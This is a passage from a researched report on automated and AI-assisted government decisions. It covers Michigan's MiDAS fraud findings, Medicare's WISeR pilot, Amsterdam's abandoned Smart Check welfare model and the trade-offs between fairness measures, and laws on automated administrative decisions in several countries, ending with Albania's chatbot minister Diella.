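| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these percentages imply about 44,000 wrongful findings of fraud, 70% of the cases reviewed. The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. It added that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The error rates therefore measure wrongful findings of fraud, not the share of people who owed nothing.

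The investigators' record is better than the software's but still bad, partly because they used the same averaged wages. Partway through the review, averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals in cases with some staff involvement, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The U.S. Department of Labor had by then disallowed averaging.

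The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and the state reassigned the agency's head in January 2017. Compensation took much longer. Bauserman started a class action in September 2015, but the Michigan Supreme Court limited it in 2019 to people whose money the agency first took on or after 9 March 2015. In 2022 the court held, by four votes to three, that people could claim damages from the state for violations of their due process rights under Michigan's constitution. Two dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a remedy. The third would have applied an earlier legal test and refused damages in this case.

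The State of Michigan (2022) then announced that it had agreed to a $20 million settlement, which a court approved in January 2024. The settlement covered about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. The agency's review had covered 49,910 people. Carr writes that some had lost homes or gone bankrupt, and still failed credit checks years after the state had cleared them.

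Michigan hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build a replacement for MiDAS. Deloitte also operates the state's Medicaid eligibility system, under contracts worth roughly $768 million since 2006. In WNYC's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, a lawyer who helped a disabled woman overturn a denial of coverage says an IT error in that system caused it. In 2027 Medicaid and food assistance will adopt stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks, which will give states more decisions to make. Axios reports that states are giving some of the extra work to AI.

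### Medicare's AI reviewers

In January 2026 CMS began a pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide which treatments Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for people over 65, should pay for. In the pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), private contractors use AI to check requests for certain treatments against Medicare's coverage rules. CMS considers these treatments, such as skin substitutes for wounds and implanted nerve stimulators, prone to waste or abuse.

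CMS pays the contractors a share of the spending their reviews prevent, which gives them a financial reason to refuse requests. Its main safeguard is that software cannot refuse a request without a licensed clinician's review. The contractors supply these clinicians and gain from refusals, so how well this works depends on whether the clinicians have the time and independence to disagree with the software.

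Pons, speaking for CMS, promised "strict oversight" and said that automated tools would support clinical judgement without replacing it, according to Raw Story. Health insurers that use similar software also insist that humans make the final decisions, but some scholars doubt that they routinely do. One critic of the pilot questioned whether officials knew how they would tell whether it was helping or hurting patients.

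Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, argues that regulators should require safety checks before insurers use AI to approve, deny or shorten care, according to The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* (2026). In Arkansas, a similar check would probably have exposed the coding error before anyone lost care. It could have compared the software's results with Fries's own calculations for a few dozen people, including some with cerebral palsy.

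## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

Unlike Arkansas, Amsterdam tested its software at length before letting it affect anyone. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a statistical model for flagging welfare applications for closer review. Its staff checked the model for bias before the launch, corrected some of what they found, and checked again during a live trial in 2023. They found new bias, and the city gave up the project.

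The childcare benefits scandal had given Dutch officials good reason for caution. In 2019 it emerged that the national government had been using an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Families fell into debt, some into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amnesty International (2023) attributes the scandal partly to the algorithm, which it calls discriminatory.

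Most of the public evidence on Smart Check comes from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city shared its code and documents as soon as the journalists asked. Data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city sent back the totals. The journalists therefore had to place some trust in the city. It could not exactly reproduce all its own earlier results, though Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

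### What the model did

Normally a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year. It also expected to keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection, since people who receive too much must pay it back. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the project's aim as preventing such debts rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

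An application went through four steps:

1. The model took 15 facts about the applicant, such as previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file.
2. It combined them into a risk score. The city used an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that works out a separate contribution for each fact and adds them up, so that staff can see what raised a score.
3. If the score was above 0.56, the model labelled the application "investigation-worthy".
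4. An investigator checked whether the label was justified. If it was, a second investigator examined the case and advised a third employee, who decided on the benefit.

*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public register of government algorithms, describes the last step. It also mentions training staff against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Smart Check was therefore a decision-support tool. It could not refuse anyone welfare, but a high score could lead to a visit from an investigator.

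The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can act as a proxy for ethnic origin. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. First, the label "investigation-worthy" was based on officials' conclusions, which the city admitted involved subjective judgement. Second, more than half of the training cases carried that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people on welfare.

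### The welfare recipients' objections

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council was an advisory body of up to 15 people, including welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff first presented the model to the council in late 2021. "We distrusted it from the start," recalled Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member.

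In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It argued that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and it objected to the use of algorithms on citizens' data without democratic control, according to the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam. Its other main argument was that processing everybody's personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

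The developers removed age and several other variables in response. This dealt with the complaint about age, but not with the objection that the city should not be scoring applicants at all. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that anything would have won over the Participation Council. He thought there was "too much emotion" in the group and that its members feared another scandal. The elected city council had less say. Its members heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot.

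### Choosing a measure of fairness

To test the model for bias, the city had to decide what to count. Lighthouse Reports published the first version's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, which show how much the outcome of the test depends on that choice.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
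| False discovery rate | Of the people it flags, what share needed no investigation? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Of the whole group, what share does it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Of the people who needed no investigation, what share does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by every measure in the table except the false discovery rate. It was unfair to Dutch applicants by that measure, because a flag against one of them was more often a mistake.

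The city chose to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would carry the same burden of needless investigations. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly concerned with the model's efficiency. The choice is defensible, but the false positive share is calculated over everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need investigating, so it does not measure how likely an applicant who has done nothing wrong is to be flagged. The false positive share was 29% higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones, while the false positive rate, which does measure that likelihood, was 70% higher.

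### The first test and the correction

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts rechecked those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

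The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few governments do. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Replacing them with the first model would have shifted the wrongful flags to other people, and Lighthouse Reports judged that model more biased against vulnerable groups overall.

The developers tried to correct the bias by reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Among cases labelled investigation-worthy, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the other cases they did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between having a non-Western nationality and being labelled investigation-worthy, so the model was less likely to learn that link through facts correlated with nationality.

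The reweighting worked on the city's chosen measure, as the model wrongly flagged similar shares of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that needed scrutiny. However, the gap in the false discovery rate grew. The city had corrected only for nationality, and the model's existing tendency to wrongly flag full-time parents got worse. Nobody at the city noticed, because its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children.

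Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned about this kind of gap. Equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, and equal results for migrant women could hide unfair treatment of those in certain neighbourhoods. Research on hiring is another reason for caution about rebalanced data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues, who adjusted hiring data until the usual measures showed parity. Data from audit studies, in which researchers test how employers treat comparable applicants, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

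### The live pilot

Between April and August 2023 (sources differ on the exact dates), the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was hardly any better at finding applications that warranted investigation. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch nationals, and it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men.

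The model probably flagged too many people because investigation-worthy cases were far more common in its training data than among real applicants, which made the threshold of 0.56 too low. The city could have raised it. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain.

Chance may account for part of it. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 women and 98 men. Women would have been wrongly flagged 22% more often than men, but a gap at least that large would occur about one time in nine even if the model treated men and women identically. Splitting the applicants into smaller groups makes the results even less certain.

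This may be why the city's account differs from the journalists'. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias test was inconclusive. "Inconclusive" seems fair for the smaller gaps. The claim of better performance is harder to accept because the journalists' figures, which came from the city's own pilot data, showed almost no improvement in accuracy. The two accounts also differ on whether caseworkers separately screened the same applications during the pilot. If they did not, as Lighthouse Reports states, the city had no up-to-date human results to compare with the model's bias.

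### The decision to stop

In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to end the project, arguing that officials had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped it. He told the city council afterwards that he would have found it "very difficult to justify" a pilot with an enormously biased algorithm. The council agreed with his decision in April 2024. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

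Some of the people who built Smart Check thought the city stopped the project too soon. De Koning accepted that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, but wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found biased. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant from outside the team, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than officials.

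Van der Vliet agreed that the old system discriminated and said welfare recipients had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the paperwork recipients must keep up with, and officials' distrust of them. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, raised the possibility of spending the money on staff who could talk to people in person.

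Berkers's argument is strong against the view that cancelling the model removed the bias, but it does not show that the model was better. The pilot gave the city little reason to think it was, and a biased caseworker can at least learn that an applicant has a good explanation. The argument does call for work on the human process, where the city has moved slowly. It has postponed a promised report on caseworkers' biases several times. In the City of Amsterdam's 2024 letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias entirely because every human has it. He announced a trial in which investigators would check some people at random as well as those they suspected. This is a sensible test because random checks show how common errors are in each group, which neither the caseworkers' files nor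 a model trained on them can show.

The city abolished the Participation Council soon after the project ended. It had proposed doing so in December 2023, according to the City of Amsterdam's *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024). A later advisory council has up to twelve seats, with at least six reserved for clients or their representatives, under the City of Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025).

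### Why the fairness measures conflict

Reweighting narrowed the gap between the groups on one measure but widened it on another. A debate about American courts had already led researchers to prove that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable.

In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scores defendants on their risk of committing another crime. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both. They were both right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected by an equation:

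FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Applied to welfare, the symbols have these meanings:

- **p**, the base rate, is the share of a group whose applications really need investigating.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who really needed investigating. It equals one minus the false discovery rate.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of people needing investigation whom the model misses.
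- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of people not needing investigation whom the model flags.

The equation follows from counting people. In a group of N applicants, pN need investigating, and the model correctly flags p(1 − FNR)N of them. By the definition of PPV, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people for each person it correctly flags. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who needed no investigation gives the false positive rate.

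Suppose there are two groups of applicants, each with 1,000 people. In group A, 10% of applications need investigating, and in group B, 20% do. The model is equally reliable for both groups. In each, half of the applications it flags need investigating (a positive predictive value, or PPV, of 0.5), and it misses 40% of the applications that need investigating (a false negative rate, or FNR, of 0.4).

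| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Need investigating | 100 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Missed | 40 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Need no investigation | 900 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 60/900 = 6.7% | 120/800 = 15% |

An innocent applicant in group B is more than twice as likely to be investigated as one in group A. Amsterdam's preferred measure, the false positive share, is also unequal, at 6% and 12%.

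Suppose the city requires a false positive rate of 6.7% in both groups. The model may then wrongly flag only 53 people in group B. If half of its flags must still be correct, it can catch only 53 of the 200 people who need investigating and misses 73% of them, compared with 40% in group A. If it must still catch 120, then 69% of its flags in group B will be correct, compared with 50% in group A, so a flag will be stronger evidence that someone needs investigating in group B than in group A. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that setting a different threshold for each group is one way to equalise error rates. In Amsterdam, this would have meant openly holding applicants to different standards according to nationality.

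When base rates differ, a model can have the same PPV, FNR and FPR in both groups only if it catches no one or never flags anyone wrongly. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so ratings that were equally reliable for both groups were bound to produce unequal error rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If a given score means the same risk in both groups, the groups cannot have the same average score among people who reoffend and also the same average score among people who do not, unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

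### What the proof leaves open

The equation applies to any way of choosing whom to investigate, including a caseworker's judgement, so it gives no reason to prefer either humans or models. It also does not explain why Smart Check failed, since the mathematics did not require the model to flag too many people or to perform no better than the staff it was meant to replace.

Lighthouse Reports overstates the result when it says that reducing bias on one measure will "invariably" increase it on another. The proof rules out equality on all the measures at once, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together. Conflicts become unavoidable only when developers can no longer improve the predictions. If the PPV in the example rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in both groups, with the FNR unchanged, the false positive rates would fall to 1.7% and 3.8%. The gap between them would shrink from 8.3 percentage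 points to 2.1, and the model would still be equally reliable for both groups.

The base rates may also be unreliable. The figures for Smart Check's first version imply that 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants needed investigating, but those percentages are based on labels that officials supplied. If officials judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, their bias accounts for some of that difference, and measures calculated from the same labels will not reveal it.

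Base rates can also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people as deciding whether to comply partly based on how the authorities will classify them, so the gap in base rates between groups is not fixed. A welfare office could narrow the gap more directly by reducing honest mistakes, which many faulty applications contain. Clearer forms or help in other languages might reduce these mistakes, especially in the groups that make the most of them.

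Equal results on every measure the city tested would not have proved the model fair. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if the data on two groups differ at all, a model can satisfy any finite list of fairness criteria and still violate another. This partly supports de Zwart's warning about ever smaller subgroups. The theorem guarantees that some difference remains, but that difference may be too small or too obscure to hurt anybody. Somebody has to decide which differences matter, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

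That judgement depends heavily on what happens to people after the model flags them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that when a screening test only leads to a second look, equal false negative rates may matter most. In Amsterdam the second look could include a home visit, so the city had good reason to worry more about false positives. De Zwart proposed using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model would be subject to the same equation and would probably also be biased in some way, but the people it wrongly flagged would get an unnecessary offer of help instead of an investigator asking for their bank statements.

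## Laws that allow a computer to issue an official decision

Amsterdam's model could send an application to an investigator, but an employee still decided whether to pay the benefit. Several countries have passed laws that let software make that kind of decision. The laws differ on how much judgement an agency may automate and on who counts as having made the decision.

### Germany's exclusion of discretion

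Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedures Act has let authorities issue an administrative act, such as a fee notice, with no human involvement if two conditions are met. According to the text reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, another legal provision must permit the automation, and there must be neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation ("weder ein Ermessen noch ein Beurteilungsspielraum"). A margin of appreciation is leeway in judging whether the facts meet a loosely worded condition, as when an examiner decides whether an essay deserves to pass.

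Under the first condition, lawmakers rather than the agency that would save staff time choose which procedures are suitable, and they have chosen few so far. *Germany* gives broadcasting fee notices and motor vehicle registration as the practical examples. Legal scholars also count traffic lights, since a red light is legally an order to stop. On some motorways, software sets the speed limits in real time, and these can count as official orders too.

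German tax law is looser and allows a fully automated assessment if there is "no reason for the individual case to be processed by officials". A risk management program picks out unusual returns for a manual check, using criteria that the tax authorities keep secret. Staff also check some returns at random, and taxpayers can ask for a human to review theirs by filling in a special section of the form. Bavaria's digital law of 2022 drops the ban on automating discretionary decisions, but requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly and to offer advice and hearings in person.

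The ban is hard to apply in some cases. Some statutes leave officials no choice of outcome but depend on a phrase such as "prevailing public interest", which a rule-based program cannot assess. Other statutes grant discretion, but when the facts leave only one lawful answer, automation may be lawful. Cases where an agency has bound itself by internal guidelines on how to use its discretion are borderline.

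An agency that automates a decision without legal permission acts unlawfully, but the decision is usually not void, so it stands unless somebody challenges it. If the decision was discretionary, it may be void from the start.

When lawmakers added section 35a, they also required authorities to consider relevant facts a person supplies that the automatic procedure would miss. The rule is sensible, but a program cannot process a fact it has no field for, so someone has to read what people submit.

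### Rules written in advance in Finland

Finland gave its agencies general permission to automate decisions instead of asking lawmakers to approve each procedure. According to the pension insurer Varma, parliament passed the law in February 2023 and it took effect that May, with an 18-month transition for systems already in use. According to Työmarkkinatori's *Instructions and support*, guidance from the state's employment service, a decision counts as automated if software concludes the matter "without being reviewed and approved by a natural person".

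An agency may automate a matter that needs no case-by-case consideration. If part of a matter does need it, the agency may automate the rest once an official has dealt with that part. For example, an official might judge whether a jobseeker had a good reason for turning down work, and the software would then apply the consequences. The software must follow processing rules that the agency has drawn up from the law and from "prior discretion", meaning choices that officials made when they wrote the rules.

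Hirvonen (2023), a doctoral researcher writing while parliament was considering the bill, notes that it covered only rule-based automation, which excludes statistical models. Agencies are also not allowed to automate their handling of appeals against their own decisions.

Finnish officials are legally answerable for their work, including work done before any case arrives. The law imposes duties on an agency when it develops a system, when it introduces the system and while the system runs. If a rule turns out to be wrong, an investigator should be able to find out who approved it. Responsibility is better placed with that person than with an official who signs whatever the software produces.

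Several Finnish agencies now automate routine decisions. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, automates work that involves no case-by-case consideration, including some cases that it opens itself. PRH, the patent and registration office, worked out beforehand which facts permit an automated decision and which rule one out. An officer takes over any application that does not meet the conditions. PRH has also published its formal decision to deploy the system. The Legal Register Centre tells people when software has resolved their case and lets them ask for a review of an automated refusal.

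These systems differ from the ones behind the scandals because they refer difficult cases to people instead of applying the same rule to every case. But a sound procedure is only indirect evidence that the decisions are sound. The share of refusals that reviewers overturn would be better evidence, although it would leave out people who never complain.

Sweden has the most permissive of these laws. Under section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, one official may make a decision, several may make it together, or an agency may make it automatically. The section does not exclude discretionary matters or require a separate law for each procedure. Swedish agencies can therefore automate quickly, but the section contains no guidance on which decisions to leave to people.

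### Australia's deeming provisions

Australian law lets the head of the social security department, the Secretary, use computer programs to make decisions, and a program's decision "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary". This is a deeming provision, a law that treats a computer's output as the decision of a named official, even if the official never saw the case. It gives the person affected a decision to appeal against and an official to name in the appeal. Australia's Migration Act also lets the minister replace some computer-made decisions with ones more favourable to the applicant.

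Whether an agency needs a deeming provision depends on what counts as a "decision". The leading case is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), which concerned a letter from the Australian Taxation Office.

Pintarich owed about A$822,000 in tax and had asked the tax office to waive roughly A$344,000 in late-payment interest. In December 2014 an officer sent him a computer-generated letter accepting a lump sum of A$839,115.43, described as including the estimated interest, Accountants Daily reports. Read literally, the letter waived all but about A$17,000 of the interest. The officer had used a bulk template and could not change its wording or its interest calculation. The letter was unsigned but had the Deputy Commissioner's name printed at the bottom, according to *‘It is a bad look’*. The tax office later maintained that it had not yet decided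 about the interest, and in May 2016 it refused to waive the outstanding amount. A senior tax officer described that refusal as "a bad look".

Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that they required two elements for a valid decision: a conclusion that somebody reached through a mental process, and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but nobody had reached the conclusion it expressed, so the tax office was free to decide the matter later.

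Justice Kerr dissented because he thought the legal meaning of a decision had to change with technology, and that an agency should not be able to disown a letter that any reasonable person would take as its decision. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. A commentator for The Tax Institute (2018) called the argument over whether there had been a decision "practically of no help in the administration of a modern taxation system".

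When software handles a case alone, no human goes through a mental process about that particular person. If the majority's test applies literally, the software's output is not a decision unless a deeming provision treats it as one. The agency then could not enforce the software's refusals, and people could not rely on its approvals. They might also lose one way to challenge the outcome in court, because the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977 mostly allows challenges to "decisions". *Deliberation and automation* argues for a flexible, modern reading of "decision".

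The case also has a narrower reading. A human officer was handling Pintarich's matter and had not made up their mind about the interest, and the software only produced a misleading letter. In a fully automated system, a court could look for the mental process among the people who wrote the rules, which is roughly where Finnish law puts it. But that seems too formal a point to decide somebody's tax bill, and a deeming provision avoids the argument.

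Australia has changed its law gradually. After the inquiry into Robodebt, the Attorney-General's Department consulted in 2024 on a common legal framework for automated decisions. In 2026 the government still told officials, in its guidance for new bills, to seek express permission for automated decisions in the relevant statute. From 10 December 2026, privacy law will also require agencies to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions their programs make or substantially shape.

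*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more technical remedy for AI agents. A public registry would tie each agent to a legally responsible person. Software would check every action against machine-readable limits on the agent's authority, and would block any action outside those limits or refer it to a named human. This could quickly show who had authorised what. A legislature would still have to say whether the agent's output counts as a decision, and the paper leaves open what basis the proposal itself would have in legislation.

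### The European right to a human decision

European Union law regulates automated decisions through the individual's rights rather than the agency's powers. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be "subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards. Public authorities mostly rely on the third exception. A German law that permits an automated fee notice therefore has to satisfy both section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act and Article 22.

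France used this exception in 2018 to allow automated administrative decisions about individuals. The Constitutional Council upheld the law that June, partly because of its safeguards. An agency must tell people that an algorithm made the decision, must not use sensitive data such as health records, and must not let the algorithm alone decide an internal appeal. The Council added that the agency must be able to explain to the person, in detail and in a form they can understand, how the algorithm handled their case. An agency therefore cannot rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

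This still allows some models trained on data, because developers can train a model once, test it and then leave it unchanged. But the duty to explain still applies, and a large language model would probably fail to meet it at present, because its explanations of its own answers are unreliable.

Article 22 would be easy to avoid if any human signature were enough. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that somebody will repay a loan. After a lender turned down an applicant, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

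The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, the applicant could have nobody to ask, because the lender does not know how the score works and the credit agency would have decided nothing. One commentator, whom *Germany* cites, objects that the court replaced an objective question, whether a human took part, with the vaguer one of how much the human relied on the score. The vaguer question is the one that matters to the applicant, but to answer it a court needs records of how often people depart from the score, and the organisation using the score holds those records.

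The ruling concerned a private company, but its reasoning could extend to government risk scores. If an agency's officials nearly always follow a score, the score itself might legally count as the decision. Australian courts would be less likely to treat it as one, because they generally look to the final operative step.

### Relaxing the rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general restriction with a general permission, but kept tight limits on decisions that use sensitive data. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them respond and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so a token signature should not be enough to avoid these duties.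 The Act gives public bodies no new power to make decisions, so that power must still come from other law.

The EU is considering a smaller change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), by AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised the package for turning away from the general ban on automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop the redesign of Article 22.

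A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again described Article 22 as a right not to be subject to such decisions. It kept a clarification that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would matter much more to banks and insurers than to public authorities, which seldom rely on the contract exception.

The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament also has a position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), which Rudl expects it to have in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). A draft by two parliamentary committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft, according to MLex (*Data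 intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026).

### Testing the line on a late payment

Interest on late tax, the subject of Pintarich's request, involves both a rule-bound decision and a discretionary one. Suppose somebody pays A$10,000 of tax 30 days late, and interest compounds daily at an annual rate of 11%. The charge is:

10,000 × [(1 + 0.11/365)^30 − 1] = A$90.81

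Once the facts are settled, nobody can choose a different figure. But suppose the person spent part of those 30 days in hospital and asks the tax office to waive the interest. Australian law allows a waiver on several grounds, including that it would be fair and reasonable. An official might consider how ill the person was and whether they could have arranged the payment beforehand.

The table applies each country's general approach to the two decisions, leaving aside any special tax rules.

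| Country | Calculating the interest | Deciding whether to waive it |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Allowed if a specific law permits it | Not allowed, unless only one answer is lawful |
| Finland | Allowed under rules written in advance | Allowed only after an official has judged the circumstances, or if advance rules settle the matter |
| Sweden | Allowed | Not excluded by the general law |
| France | Allowed with safeguards | Possible with an algorithm that the agency controls and can explain |
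| Australia | Allowed if the statute permits it | Legally uncertain; the Ombudsman advises against it |

An agency can let a computer decide more cases by replacing case-by-case discretion with a rule. For example, a program could apply a rule that waives the interest for anyone who was in hospital for more than half of the period. Finnish law allows for choices made in advance, but an Australian court might find that the agency had fettered its discretion by binding itself to the rule. The rule would treat people consistently, but someone who spent ten days in hospital and the next twenty caring for a dying parent would still owe the interest unless an official could make an exception.

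The calculation can also be wrong, if the software has the wrong payment date or the tax was never due. A ban on automating discretion does not prevent such errors. It would not have stopped Robodebt, because the law left no discretion over how much income a person had earned, and the software got that amount wrong.

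## An AI system named as a minister in Albania

In September 2025, Albania gave a chatbot called Diella the title of minister, although no law authorised it to make decisions. German, Finnish and Australian law, by contrast, lets software make certain decisions without giving it a title. Diella's name means "sun", and it appears on screen as a woman in traditional Albanian dress. The prime minister, Edi Rama, promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025).

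Albania has a corruption problem for such a system to work on. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026), a policy paper for the civil society group European Movement Albania, reports that prosecutors have brought corruption cases against 30 former senior officials and that courts have convicted ten officials. Transparency International ranks the country 91st out of 182 on perceived corruption. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and Rama presented Diella as part of that effort.

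### From chatbot to cabinet

Diella began work on 19 January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website through which Albanians use most public services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it in cooperation with Microsoft. By September, Diella had recorded 972,000 interactions with users, and 36,000 documents from the website carried its digital seal, according to the Albanian Government. Applying a digital seal confirms where a document came from and does not involve deciding its contents.

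Prime Minister Rama presented the new cabinet on 11 September. Diella would oversee all public procurement, according to IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025). Rama described Diella as a cabinet member who was "not present physically but has been created virtually", as quoted in CP24's *Albania’s prime minister appoints an AI-generated ‘minister’ to tackle corruption* (2025).

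A week later, in parliament, Rama described the job rather differently. In the speech, which the Albanian Government has published, he called Diella the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence and spoke mostly about getting the whole administration to adopt AI. He said a new body of Albanian and foreign experts, called AI 4, would support Diella and would have the power to make ministries use AI.

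Rama also told the deputies that Diella could address them only during his own speaking time, and asked them to give it the floor. Two large screens then showed a three-minute speech in which the avatar said that the constitution speaks of duties and accountability and "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". Opposition deputies banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. The opposition boycotted the vote on the government's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament, according to *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025).

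Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, thought the avatar had helped Rama by distracting the opposition, which disputed the fairness of that year's election but had ended up arguing about the avatar.

### What the president signed

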